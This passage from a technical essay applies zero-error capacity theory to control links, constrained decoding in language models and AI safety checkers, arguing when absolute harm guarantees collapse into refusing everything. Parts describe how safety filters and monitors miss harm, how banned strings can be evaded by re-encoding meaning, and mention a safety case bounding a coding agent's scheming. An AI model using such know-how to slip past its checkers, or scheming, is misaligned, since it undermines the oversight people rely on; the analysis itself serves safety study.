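A perfect link needs to carry more than log2 λ bits per step to keep x bounded. Each step stretches the interval in which x may lie by a factor of λ, and R bits cut it into 2^R parts, so the interval can stay bounded only if 2^R is greater than λ. Sahai and Mitter give an example with λ = 3/2, disturbances of at most 1/2 in magnitude and a link of one bit per step. The sensor sends only the sign of x, and the controller subtracts 3/2 if x is positive and adds 3/2 otherwise. If x starts between 0 and 2, then λx lies between 0 and 3, the correction moves it to between −3/2 and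 3/2, and the disturbance leaves it between −2 and 2. By symmetry the same holds for negative x, so x stays between −2 and 2 forever.

On a noisy link, the capacity required depends on the engineer's goal. For a receiver that only has to track the state, Matveev and Savkin's *Shannon Zero Error Capacity and the Problem of Almost Sure Observability* proves that the error can be kept bounded if C0 is above log2 λ. If C0 is below log2 λ, the error is unbounded with probability one, whatever the sensor and the receiver do. Both results hold for any memoryless channel with finitely many symbols and for disturbances of any size, however small. The theorems don't settle the case where C0 equals log2 λ. For a plant with several unstable directions, the threshold is the sum of their logarithms.

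The proof builds a zero-error code from any tracker whose error never exceeds some bound b. We choose one initial disturbance between −D and D and apply none afterward. After m steps, the plant has stretched this range to a length of 2Dλ^m, which has room for about (D/b)λ^m states more than 2b apart. Each of these states represents a message. The tracker's estimate is within b of the true state, so it identifies the message. In m uses, the channel therefore conveys one of about (D/b)λ^m messages without error, and the rate approaches log2 λ as m grows. Reducing D changes only the factor D/b, which does not affect the limiting rate.

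The tracker might still have succeeded only because the noise happened to be favorable. To rule this out, Matveev and Savkin repeat the construction endlessly in successive blocks. There are only finitely many codes of a given length, so some code must recur infinitely often, and over those repetitions every possible noise pattern occurs. A code that decodes correctly under every pattern is a zero-error code, so its rate cannot exceed C0.

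Without disturbances, the requirement is much weaker. Ordinary capacity above log2 λ is enough, because the only unknown is the starting state and later messages can correct earlier mistakes about it. Disturbances add something new to report at every step, and the plant magnifies any mistake about it. Nair (2011), in *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation*, attributes the stricter requirement to disturbances that follow no statistical law and so do not average out in the long run, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Matveev and Savkin obtained the same threshold for independent random disturbances.

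Nair's own theory uses no probabilities, because people use control in safety-critical settings, where performance must hold every time, whereas an occasional lost call is acceptable in a telephone network. He describes each unknown only by the range of values it can take. To measure what an observation reveals, he puts two values in the same group if the receiver could confuse them, directly or through a chain of other values, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. If the sender may use all five symbols of the pentagon, a chain of neighbours links them into one group, so the information is zero. Limiting the sender to Shannon's five safe words gives five groups, and the information is log2 5 bits over two uses.

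Nair proved that the highest rate of this information over a memoryless channel equals C0, a counterpart to Shannon's theorem for C. He used this to recover the tracking result without assuming anything about probabilities. Keeping errors bounded requires C0 to be at least log2 λ, and any C0 above log2 λ is enough. The guarantee covers everything that can happen within the assumed ranges, but no longer applies if a disturbance goes outside them.

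### Steering needs less than tracking

An engineer who wants to steer the plant, and not just track it, needs Shannon's zero-error capacity with feedback, written here as C0F. It applies when the sender learns what the receiver got, and it can be larger than C0. Saberi, Farokhi and Nair (2021) proved in *Zero-Error Feedback Capacity for Bounded Stabilization and Finite-State Additive Noise Channels* that keeping the state bounded requires C0F to be at least log2 λ, and that any C0F above log2 λ is enough. The sensor doesn't need a separate return line, because it can work out what the controller received from how the plant responds.

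On the five-symbol ring, feedback raises zero-error capacity from 1.161 bits (C0) to log2(5/2), or 1.322 bits (C0F). A plant with λ = 2.4 needs 1.263 bits per step, which lies between the two. A controller can therefore keep the plant within fixed limits forever over this link, but a distant observer without feedback cannot track an uncontrolled plant of the same kind with bounded error. On lines that flip or erase digits, C0 and C0F are both 0, because feedback does not help when every pair of symbols is confusable.

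Saberi and colleagues also allow for links with memory, where one error affects the chance of the next. They show that if C0 is not zero for a binary line with memory, then C0F = 1 − h, where h is the rate at which the number of possible noise patterns grows with length, in bits per digit. Suppose flips are always at least three digits apart. Repeating each digit three times and taking a majority vote never fails, so C0 is at least 1/3. The number of possible noise patterns grows by a factor of about 1.466 per digit, so h is 0.551 and C0F is 0.449. A controller can therefore keep any plant with λ below 1.36 within fixed limits, even if the line flips a third of its digits. If the line flips only one digit in a million but the flips can fall anywhere, the controller cannot do this for any λ above 1.

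*Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making* reports that no digital algorithm can determine, for every channel description, whether the channel is good enough for bounded tracking. It shows that an idealised analog machine, which computes with exact real numbers, could do so.

### When a bound on the average is enough

Many engineers would settle for a weaker guarantee than a fixed limit on x, such as a bounded *mean square*. This means that the average of x² over the noise stays below some constant at all times, which allows large deviations if they are rare enough.

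Sahai and Mitter showed that neither C nor C0 gives the right threshold for keeping the mean square of the state x bounded. In their example, the channel carries real numbers and loses half of them, and λ = 3/2. Whenever a number arrives, the controller can return the state to zero, apart from the next disturbance. When a number is lost, x² grows by a factor of (3/2)² = 2.25. Since 2.25 × 1/2 is greater than 1, runs of losses push the mean square towards infinity, even though C is infinite. The average size of x stays bounded, because 3/2 × 1/2 is less than 1. C0 is too pessimistic a measure, since it is 0 for every such channel, including those that keep the mean square bounded.

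The right measure is *anytime capacity*. Messages enter the encoder one after another, and the receiver revises its estimates of all past messages as more symbols arrive. A system has anytime reliability α if the probability of any error in the messages more than d steps old is at most K × 2^(−αd), for some constant K and every delay d. The anytime capacity C_any(α) is the highest rate at which this is possible, and it lies between C0 and C. Ordinary error exponents also describe an exponential fall in error probability, but they allow a new code for each block length. Anytime reliability requires a single encoder to work for every delay, because the controller cannot predict how long a mistake will last.

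During a mistake that lasts d steps, x can grow by a factor of λ^d and x² by a factor of λ^(2d). To keep the mean square bounded, the probability of such a mistake must fall at least as fast as λ^(−2d), which corresponds to α = 2 log2 λ. Sahai and Mitter proved that this requires an anytime capacity with feedback of at least log2 λ at this α, and that slightly more in both rate and reliability is enough.

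### One packet in ten

Let λ be 2, let the disturbance be at most 1/2 in either direction, and let the link lose each packet independently with probability 0.1. The plant needs more than 1 bit per step. One-bit packets would give an ordinary capacity of only 0.9 bits per step, so we use two-bit packets and send the sensor feedback on which ones arrived. The ordinary capacity C is then 1.8 bits per step, but the zero-error capacity is 0 both without feedback (C0) and with it (C0F).

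The sensor and the controller track an interval of width W, centred on zero, that is certain to contain x. The sensor divides it into quarters and sends the number of the quarter that contains x. If the packet arrives, the controller moves the middle of that quarter to zero. The plant then doubles the quarter's width to W/2 and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the new width is W/2 + 1. If the packet is lost, the new width is 2W + 1.

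Apart from the disturbance, each step multiplies W² by 1/4 with probability 0.9 and by 4 with probability 0.1. The average factor is 0.225 + 0.4 = 0.625, which is below 1, so the mean square stays bounded. If W starts at 2, the average of W² never exceeds 12.6, and since x is at most W/2 in size, the mean square of x stays below 3.2. Larger packets cannot reduce the 0.4 term, which is λ² × 0.1, because a larger packet helps only when it arrives.

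No fixed limit on x holds forever, though, because a long enough run of losses can break any limit, and such a run eventually occurs with probability one. During a run of losses the controller receives no information, and a disturbance that keeps pushing one way takes the state from 0 to (2^k − 1)/2 after k losses. Ten losses in a row take it to 511.5. At 100 packets per second, the first such run occurs after about three and a half years on average. Twenty losses in a row take the state past 524,000, and the average wait for such a run is about 35 billion years.

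Each further loss doubles the deviation and is ten times less likely. In the worst case, the chance of exceeding a limit B therefore falls roughly as B^-3.32, where 3.32 is log2 10. The averages of x² and |x|³ stay bounded, but the average of x⁴ does not, because 2⁴ × 0.1 is greater than 1. Sahai and Mitter proved that no controller can do better than a power law of this kind over a memoryless channel with finitely many symbols if C0F is 0. If C0F is large enough, the state stays within fixed limits. There is no intermediate case, such as very large deviations becoming exponentially rare. Channels with infinitely many symbols can be exceptions. A link with Gaussian noise also has a C0 of 0, but in Sahai and Mitter's scheme the chance of a deviation falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve.

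For a control link, a natural measure of usable capacity is the largest λ that it can handle. In the second part of their work, Sahai and Mitter give an exact formula for the anytime capacity of the binary erasure channel with feedback. With one bit per packet and one packet in ten lost, it yields these limits:

| What the engineer demands | λ must be below | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Large states are rare, at no particular rate | 1.866 | 0.900 (C) |
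| The average of x² stays bounded | 1.754 | 0.811 |
| The average of x⁴ stays bounded | 1.590 | 0.669 |
| The average of x¹⁰ stays bounded | 1.258 | 0.331 |
| x never leaves some fixed range | 1 | 0 (C0F) |

Requiring a bounded mean square therefore lowers this link's usable capacity to about a tenth below its ordinary capacity. Stricter requirements lower it further, and requiring a fixed range rules out every unstable plant.

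The mean-square results assume a controller that can make corrections of any size, but real motors have limits. With λ = 2, a controller limited to corrections of 500 cannot bring back a state of 511.5, because the plant doubles it to 1,023 before the correction, and the state then keeps growing. Sahai and Mitter conclude that a hard limit on corrections makes zero-error capacity with feedback necessary after all. Without that capacity, an engineer can still make failure very rare. If the link loses one packet in a hundred instead of one in ten, the chance that ten given packets are all lost falls from 10^-10 to 10^-20. These figures again assume independent losses, and a jammed radio link can lose ten packets in a row much more often.

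How serious an error is also depends on what happens to the output afterwards. Sahai and Mitter compare the controller with a bystander who receives reports about the same plant after someone else has stabilised it. The link loses half the reports, but the bystander can guess zero whenever one goes missing and the mean squared error stays bounded, because a wrong guess has no effect on the plant's next state. A controller's mistake affects the next state, and the plant magnifies it. A chatbot that answers unrelated questions is more like the bystander, and an AI agent that acts on its own earlier outputs is more like the controller. The analogy is imperfect, since an agent's task need not magnify errors by a fixed factor and a single chatbot answer can be catastrophic.

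## Forbidding outputs that can be recognised exactly

An absolute guarantee against errors on a noisy link limits how much can be sent, because the receiver cannot tell some inputs apart. This problem does not arise when a program checks a chatbot's reply for a particular password, since the password is either there or not. If the forbidden outputs form a definite list or pattern of strings that a program can recognise without error, the program can block all of them and nothing else.

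Shannon solved this problem in the first part of his 1948 paper, before he brought in noise. His noiseless channel delivers every signal intact but does not allow certain sequences. In his telegraph example, the symbols are a dot, a dash, a letter space and a word space, which last 2, 4, 3 and 6 units of time, and a space may not follow another space. He defined the capacity of such a channel as the rate at which the number of allowed signals grows with their duration:

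C = lim log2 N(T) / T,

where N(T) counts the allowed signals that last T units of time. For the telegraph this comes to 0.539 bits per unit of time. Without the rule about spaces it would be 0.597.

### Counting the strings that remain

Suppose binary text may not contain the string 11. An allowed string of length n ends either in 0, after any allowed string of length n−1, or in 01, after any allowed string of length n−2. The number of allowed strings of length n is therefore N(n) = N(n−1) + N(n−2), which gives 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. If N(n) grows like x^n, then x² = x + 1, so x is the golden ratio, 1.618. The text can therefore carry log2 1.618 = 0.694 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit without the restriction.

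If the text may not contain ten 1s in a row, an allowed string can end in a 0 followed by zero to nine 1s. The number of allowed strings of length n, N(n), is then the sum of the ten previous counts. For long strings, this number grows by a factor of x = 1.9990 with each symbol, so the text can carry 0.9993 bits per symbol, out of a possible 1. Each further 1 in the forbidden run roughly halves the loss, so banning one long string barely reduces the information the text can carry.

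Shannon's method works for any finite list of forbidden strings. We define a *state* that records how much of a forbidden string the text currently ends with, and make a table of how many symbols lead from each state to each next state. The table's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the number of allowed strings eventually grows with each added symbol, and the capacity is the logarithm of that eigenvalue.

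Data storage has relied on such constraints for decades. *Codes for Digital Recorders* (Immink et al., 1998) traces many of its techniques to Shannon's paper, which did not mention storage. A compact disc keeps at least two and at most ten 0s between successive 1s, which limits its capacity to 0.542 bits per symbol. *A Note on the Shannon Capacity of Run-Length-Limited Codes* (Ashley and Siegel) proved that the capacity under such limits is always an irrational number. A code that turns a fixed number of data bits into a fixed number of symbols can therefore approach capacity but never reach it.

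Allowing rare violations raises the rate very little here. If one string in a thousand may break the rule against 11, the rate of long strings rises by at most about 0.0003 bits per symbol, because only those rare strings can contain 11. On the line that flips one digit in a hundred, by contrast, accepting rare errors raises the achievable rate from 0 to almost 0.919 bits per symbol.

### The closest allowed model

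Counting gives every string equal weight, but a language model gives strings very different probabilities. If a guarantee changes the model's output distribution from p to q, the usual measure of how far it has moved the model from its original behaviour is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log2(q(y)/p(y)). This is the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of y's new probability to its original one.

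Let A be the set of allowed outputs and p(A) the probability that the model p produces one of them. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that the closest allowed distribution to p is p conditioned on A. It gives forbidden outputs probability zero and divides the probability of every allowed output by p(A). The logarithm in the formula is then −log2 p(A) for every allowed output, so the divergence is −log2 p(A) as well. For any other distribution q on A,

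D(q‖p) = D(q‖p conditioned on A) − log2 p(A),

and since the first term on the right is never negative, no q does better.

If 1% of the model's probability is forbidden, conditioning on the allowed outputs changes its distribution by −log2 0.99 = 0.0145 bits for the whole output, not for each token. Conditioning also preserves the relative probabilities of allowed outputs. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model gives a sentence saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of one saying Africa. If both sentences are allowed, that ratio is the same after conditioning.

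The two measures of loss agree when all strings are equally likely. A random string of 1,000 binary digits has a 61% chance of containing no run of ten 1s. The divergence is therefore −log2 0.61, or 0.7 bits, which equals a loss of 0.0007 bits per digit.

The simplest way to sample from the conditioned distribution is *rejection sampling*, in which a program draws whole outputs from the model until one is allowed. On average this takes 1/p(A) draws:

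| Share of probability forbidden | Divergence, bits | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0145 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 1,000 |

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how many draws a particular request will need. The share also depends on the prompt. A ban on one passage adds almost no draws on ordinary requests, but the last row may apply to a prompt that asks for the passage outright.

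### How to make a probability exactly zero

Most systems avoid repeated draws by controlling each token as the model writes. The decoder, the program that picks tokens from the model's scores, replaces a forbidden token's score with minus infinity, so the softmax gives it probability zero. Any finite score, however low, leaves the probability above zero. In one *Antislop* experiment, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) ban tokens by subtracting 100 from their scores, which multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10^-44.

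*Grammar-constrained decoding* computes a new mask at every step. A parser checks the text against a formal grammar, such as the rules of JSON, a common data format, and allows only tokens after which the text can still be completed correctly. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every finished output obeys the grammar, because the decoder allows the end marker only when the text is complete. The proof does not cover text that a length limit cuts off. In the strictest case, an allow-list, the grammar contains only a fixed set of replies.

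Truncated sampling also gives some tokens zero probability, by discarding unlikely ones, but these zeros are not dependable. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Forbidden strings rarely line up with tokens. Paech and colleagues note that if a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks other words that start with "cat". When they used this method to ban 8,000 overused phrases in a 12-billion-parameter model, the writing-quality score fell to 28 out of 100. Their own sampler waits until a whole forbidden phrase has appeared, then goes back to the phrase's first token and chooses again. It preserved quality but reduced speed by 69% to 96%.

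### Why masking is not conditioning

Masking only the tokens that would break the rule does not, in general, produce the conditioned distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar allows 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Conditioning gives each allowed string probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 probability 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four to be 0.

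Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show how to calculate the divergence that masking causes. Each step in a string adds log2(1/α) bits, where α is the probability the model gave the allowed tokens. In the five-digit example, 00000 has four forced steps that add 1 bit each and the other strings have none, so the average is 2 bits. Conditioning causes a divergence of log2(32/17), or 0.91 bits.

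The same thing happens with the rule against 11. If the writer flips a fair coin for each digit and the mask forces a 0 after every 1, the text carries 0.667 bits per symbol, below the capacity of 0.694. Each 1 also uses up the next position, so to reach capacity the writer must choose 1 only 38% of the time when both digits are allowed.

To match conditioning, the decoder would have to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would then produce a valid ending without the mask. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches conditioning at a step only if this chance is the same for every allowed token. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ban on the word "malaria". Conditioning makes the model less likely to start a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, whereas masking lets the sentence begin and then forces a different ending.

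Computing these chances exactly can be infeasible. Kim and colleagues imagine a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a rule that allows only correct solutions. A program can check a solution quickly, but to choose the puzzle with the right probabilities, the conditioned model would have to determine which puzzles can be solved. No efficient token-by-token model can do this in general if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

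Sampling from the conditioned distribution is easier in some cases. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives a method for models that refine many tokens at once. If a machine with finitely many states can check the rule, the method samples exactly from the conditioned distribution at each refinement step. For ordinary models, Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate, from the state of the parser, how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. Across 14 grammars for a formal language, the program reduced the divergence from the conditioned distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under masking, at nearly the same speed. The program only reweights the allowed tokens, so forbidden tokens keep a probability of exactly zero.

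### What masking does to quality

Most measurements of output quality concern required formats, not forbidden content. A required format is a demanding constraint because a model that would otherwise begin with a sentence assigns little probability to the opening brace of a JSON object.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower an answer's expected accuracy if the mask allows the correct string and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the probability of an allowed string by the α of each step, and since no α exceeds 1, the probability cannot fall. In the paper's tests on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, masked answers were at least as accurate as unmasked ones with the same prompt and format. The proof does not cover masks on the reasoning itself, which may remove good lines of thought along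 with bad ones.

Other measurements differ on where the losses come from. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking six open models for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask lowered it by 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy from the request, although masking lowered the score of one, GPT-5.4 nano, by 59 points on mathematics problems in XML, another data format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the request had little effect on three open models, while the mask lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

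Very small models can do even worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid form, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with instructions alone to 48% with a mask. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced a correctly formatted entry for 180 minutes. One possible explanation is that the mask ruled out the spacing or field order in which the model would have written the right answer. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes a single correct string.

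Much of the lost accuracy returns if the model reasons before the mask applies. Reddy and colleagues had a model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the masked answer with the draft in its context. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating reasoning from formatting.

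Masking's effect on response time depends heavily on the software. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured delays of 3.6 to 8.2 times the normal response time on small models. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, however, masked outputs took slightly less time than unmasked ones.

### Forbidden strings and forbidden meanings

A mask guarantees that certain strings never appear, but harm usually comes from what a text means and what people do with it. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", but his theory shows why banning strings cannot keep a meaning out. Binary text without 11 can still carry 0.694 bits per symbol. This remaining capacity keeps the loss from the ban small, but it also lets a long enough text convey any message, including the forbidden content in another form. For example, if a writer sends 0 as 0 and 1 as 10, the text never contains 11, yet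 a reader who knows the rule can recover every original string, including 11, which is sent as 1010.

Ordinary language offers many such codes, including synonyms, misspellings and other languages. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models describe words in Italian under the rules of Taboo, which forbid certain related words. People guessed the word from 38.1% of the descriptions when a mask enforced the ban, and from 23.4% when the prompt only asked the models to avoid the related words. The study had only eight human participants, and some masked descriptions included the target word itself, which the mask did not ban. Even so, the mask did not stop the models from conveying the idea.

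The same masks blocked a lot of harmless text. One forbidden phrase, "per la miseria", contains the common Italian words "per" (for) and "la" (the). The stricter of Candussio and colleagues' two masks therefore removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width).

An allow-list comes closest to a guarantee about meaning, because people can read every possible reply before the system goes into use. But the effect of a reply also depends on the question. Even a reply as ordinary as "yes" is dangerous if someone has asked whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia.

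## Forbidding outputs whose harm cannot be seen with certainty

A pharmacist and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words. The same reply is dangerous only if the poisoner receives it, and a program that processes only the conversation cannot determine who is asking. No list of forbidden strings solves this problem, because the harm depends on something outside the text.

Suppose that every *situation* is either harmful or harmless, and that a *checker* passes or blocks each output. The checker receives only an *observation*, such as a text, a camera image or a score, which the situation produces with some randomness. In Shannon's terms, the situation is the symbol sent and the observation is the symbol received. A *miss* is a harmful output that the checker passes.

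### The no-miss rule

A checker that must never miss may pass an observation only if no harmful situation can produce it. Suppose a harmful situation s produces the observation y with probability W(y|s), and the checker passes y with probability a(y). The chance of a miss in s is at least W(y|s) × a(y). If W(y|s) is above zero, this product is zero only when a(y) is zero, so choosing at random whether to pass y does not help. The best checker that never misses blocks every observation that some harmful situation can produce and passes everything else.

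The usable capacity of this checker is the share of harmless outputs that yield an observation no harmful output could produce. Suppose the checker sees only a colour. Harmless outputs show green 70% of the time, yellow 25% and orange 5%, while harmful outputs show only orange or red. The checker can pass green and yellow, which is 95% of harmless outputs. If one harmful output in a billion shows yellow, the checker has to block yellow too, and the share falls to 70%. If another one in a billion shows green, the share falls to zero. Someone who accepts missing two harmful outputs in a billion can still pass 95% of harmless ones.

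With continuous scores, each score has probability zero, so the rule applies to sets of scores, and the checker may pass a set only if its probability under harm is zero. The worst case is *absolute continuity*, in which every set with probability zero under harm also has probability zero among harmless cases. University of Maryland lecture notes give the version for discrete symbols, in which one probability is zero wherever the other is. Under this condition, a checker that never misses harm passes nothing. The opposite extreme is a pair of *mutually singular* distributions, which MIT OpenCourseWare notes define by a set that has probability 0 under one and 1 under the other. A checker can then pass all harmless cases without missing any harmful ones. Many real systems may lie between these extremes.

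*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves a version of the no-miss rule for robots and measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse to follow it. In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze that contains a randomly placed block. Before each action, a safety filter either accepts the action or brakes the ball. The filter works from a *latent*, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarize the camera images and sensor readings. The researchers grouped similar latents and actions into cells and allowed one decision per cell, so a filter with no misses on the logged data must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action. Such a filter refuses 96% to 97% of safe actions when it uses the planner's own latent, and 44% to 46% when it uses a latent from a separate network trained only to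 predict safety.

The planner's latent does so badly because it leaves out the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The camera images showed the difference, but the planner's latent put both scenes of every pair in the same cell.

Trained filters that could decide differently within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of unsafe actions refused far fewer safe actions, 30% with the planner's latent and 16% with the safety latent. But the 2% was an average over all unsafe actions, and the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block.

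Zero misses on logged data are not an absolute guarantee either. On new data, the one-decision-per-cell filter with the safety latent accepted more than 1% of unsafe actions, even though it refused 42% to 44% of safe ones.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Consider a checker that gives every output a harm score. Harmless scores follow the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow N(6,1). The checker passes scores below a threshold t. Its miss rate is δ = Φ(t − 6), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and it passes a share Φ(t) of harmless outputs. Eliminating t gives

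share passed = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 6).

No other rule based on this score can pass more harmless outputs at the same miss rate. If the means are 10 apart, 10 replaces 6 in the formula.

| Allowed miss rate | Harmless outputs passed, means 6 apart | Harmless outputs passed, means 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 89% | over 99.9999% |
| 10^-9 | 50% | 99.997% |
| 10^-12 | 15% | 99.8% |
| 10^-20 | 0.06% | 77% |
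| 0 | none | none |

To miss no harmful outputs, a checker would need a threshold of minus infinity, because harmful outputs can produce any score. It would have to block even an output that scores −10, though that score is about 10^34 times more likely to come from a harmless output than from a harmful one.

Scoring the same output several times, with independent noise each time, increases the separation. Averaging k scores reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √k, so the means end up 6√k standard deviations apart. Three scores give a separation of 10.4, slightly more than in the last column. With ten scores and a threshold halfway between the means, the checker misses about one harmful output in 10^21 and wrongly blocks harmless outputs just as rarely. As with long codes on a noisy line, the error rates fall exponentially with the number of scores but never reach zero.

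The looks have to be independent, so running the same classifier again doesn't count. Different classifiers may not be independent either, since a text written to deceive one may deceive similar ones. Further looks don't help if the text contains no evidence of harm, as with the pharmacist and the poisoner. Harmful and harmless cases then have identical score distributions, so a checker that misses only one harmful case in a million can pass only one harmless case in a million.

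### The collapse argument

The last row of the table suggests a general argument that absolute guarantees make AI systems useless:

1. An absolute guarantee means that harm has probability exactly zero.
2. Every observation could come from a harmful situation.
3. So the only checker that can give the guarantee is one that refuses everything.
4. A system that refuses everything is useless.

Many safety arguments do not require the probability of harm to be exactly zero. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case is meant to show that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000, with this allowance split equally between mistakes and scheming by the agent. The collapse argument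 does not apply to a nonzero target like this one. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that verifying safety is intractable even with some tolerance for error, but this claim is about computational difficulty and does not follow from overlapping observations.

Anyone who means literally zero must still state which situations the guarantee covers. For example, a guarantee for a bank's chatbot could cover only requests from the bank's staff. Narrowing the scope can make zero achievable, but the guarantee then doesn't cover requests from anyone else.

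The premise that most needs defending is that every observation could come from a harmful situation. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system for which it holds. The system's state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the filter receives only x₁. The coordinate x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero, and the system becomes unsafe once x₂ is large enough. The filter receives the same constant x₁ whether x₂ stays at zero or grows. Every reading is therefore compatible with an unsafe state, and no monitor using the same readings can detect the danger, however long it runs. Comparing the filter's predictions with later readings doesn't help, because its model predicts x₁ perfectly.

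Small changes to this system make a guarantee possible. If x₂ shrinks by itself instead of growing, it stays within a known range, and the filter can allow for the worst value in that range by keeping further from danger. The same approach works if the harm from x₂ levels off as x₂ grows. If x₂ affects the motion of x₁, so that x₁ changes at the rate u + c·x₂, where u is the control input and c is not zero, the filter can calculate x₂ exactly by subtracting u from the observed rate and dividing by c. It needs a series of readings to find that rate, because a single reading of x₁ gives no information about x₂.

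A designer can also add an observation that harmful situations cannot produce. Suppose a program releases code only with a proof that it meets a specification, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Code that violates the specification can then never produce the observation "valid proof". The usable capacity is the share of acceptable code for which the program finds a proof. This guarantee covers only harms that the specification describes. For example, a specification that rules out only crashes permits code that steals passwords without crashing.

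Bounded noise has a similar effect. In the score example, suppose the noise can never exceed 4 units in either direction but otherwise follows the bell curve. Harmful outputs then always score at least 2, so the checker can pass everything below 2 without a miss. That is 97.7% of harmless outputs. The result depends strongly on the bound:

| Largest possible noise | Harmless outputs passed with no misses | Chance that unbounded normal noise is larger |
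|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 6 × 10^-5 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 7 | 16% | 3 × 10^-12 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 10^-15 |
| no limit | none | – |

If the noise were unbounded, testing could refute a bound of 4 fairly quickly. But finding noise larger than 8 would take about 10^15 tests, so a bound of 8 has to be justified by the system's design.

The conclusion that the checker must refuse everything is valid if the checker can only pass or block outputs and its observations are fixed. But the observations often aren't fixed. For instance, a pharmacist could prove their identity with a licence, which would give the checker an observation that poisoners without a licence can't produce.

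A checker that refuses every output is useless, because it passes no harmless ones. The larger system may still be useful if it can fall back on a person or on replies that people have approved in advance. But the fallback has to be safe too. In the maze, refusing an action means braking, and the guarantee assumes that braking keeps the ball safe. The same assumption would fail for an aircraft in flight. A chatbot that refuses to tell someone what to do about an overdose may also cause harm.

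Even partial refusal can make a system much less useful. In the experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the episodes where this was possible, both with no filter and with the filter on the safety latent. With the filter on the planner's latent, it reached the goal in only 39%.

### Zero in a model and zero in the world

A defender of the collapse argument can reply that every observation in the physical world could come from a harmful situation, and that proofs and bounds only seem to rule this out. A bit can flip in the memory of the computer running a proof checker, the part that limits the noise can break, and a thief can steal a pharmacist's licence.

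Engineers who study the detection of signals in noise have long distrusted models that allow detection without error. Slepian (1958), in *Some comments on the detection of Gaussian signals in Gaussian noise*, pointed out that a common model allowed detection with arbitrarily small error in many practical cases, and explained why this made the model inadequate for engineering. Selin (1961), in *Some simple examples of singular detection of continuous signals in noise*, advised against such noise models. Pierre (1969), in *Singular non-Gaussian measures in detection and estimation theory*, wrote that models with a zero-error detector are "usually not acceptable".

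Root explains where the perfect detection comes from in *Singular Gaussian Measures in Detection Theory*. Suppose a receiver must decide which of two known signals is present in Gaussian noise. We split the received wave into components whose noise is independent. If the signals differ by dₙ in component n, and the noise there has variance λₙ, their squared separation is the sum of dₙ²/λₙ over all components. If this sum is finite, the distributions overlap, as the bell curves do, and some chance of error remains. If it is infinite, the receiver can tell the signals apart with certainty. In the score example, each look adds 36 to the sum, so certainty would take infinitely many looks. A continuous wave has infinitely many components even if it lasts only a second, which is why some models allow perfect detection in a finite time.

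Two common explanations for why this never happens in practice are that measurements are inaccurate and that engineers never know the noise exactly. Both are true, but Root found them insufficient because careful engineers could keep reducing these errors without limit. He argued instead that heat creates noise in every electrical system, up to frequencies so high that quantum effects matter, while any real signal has finite energy. The sum is therefore finite, and the chance of error has a lower limit above zero.

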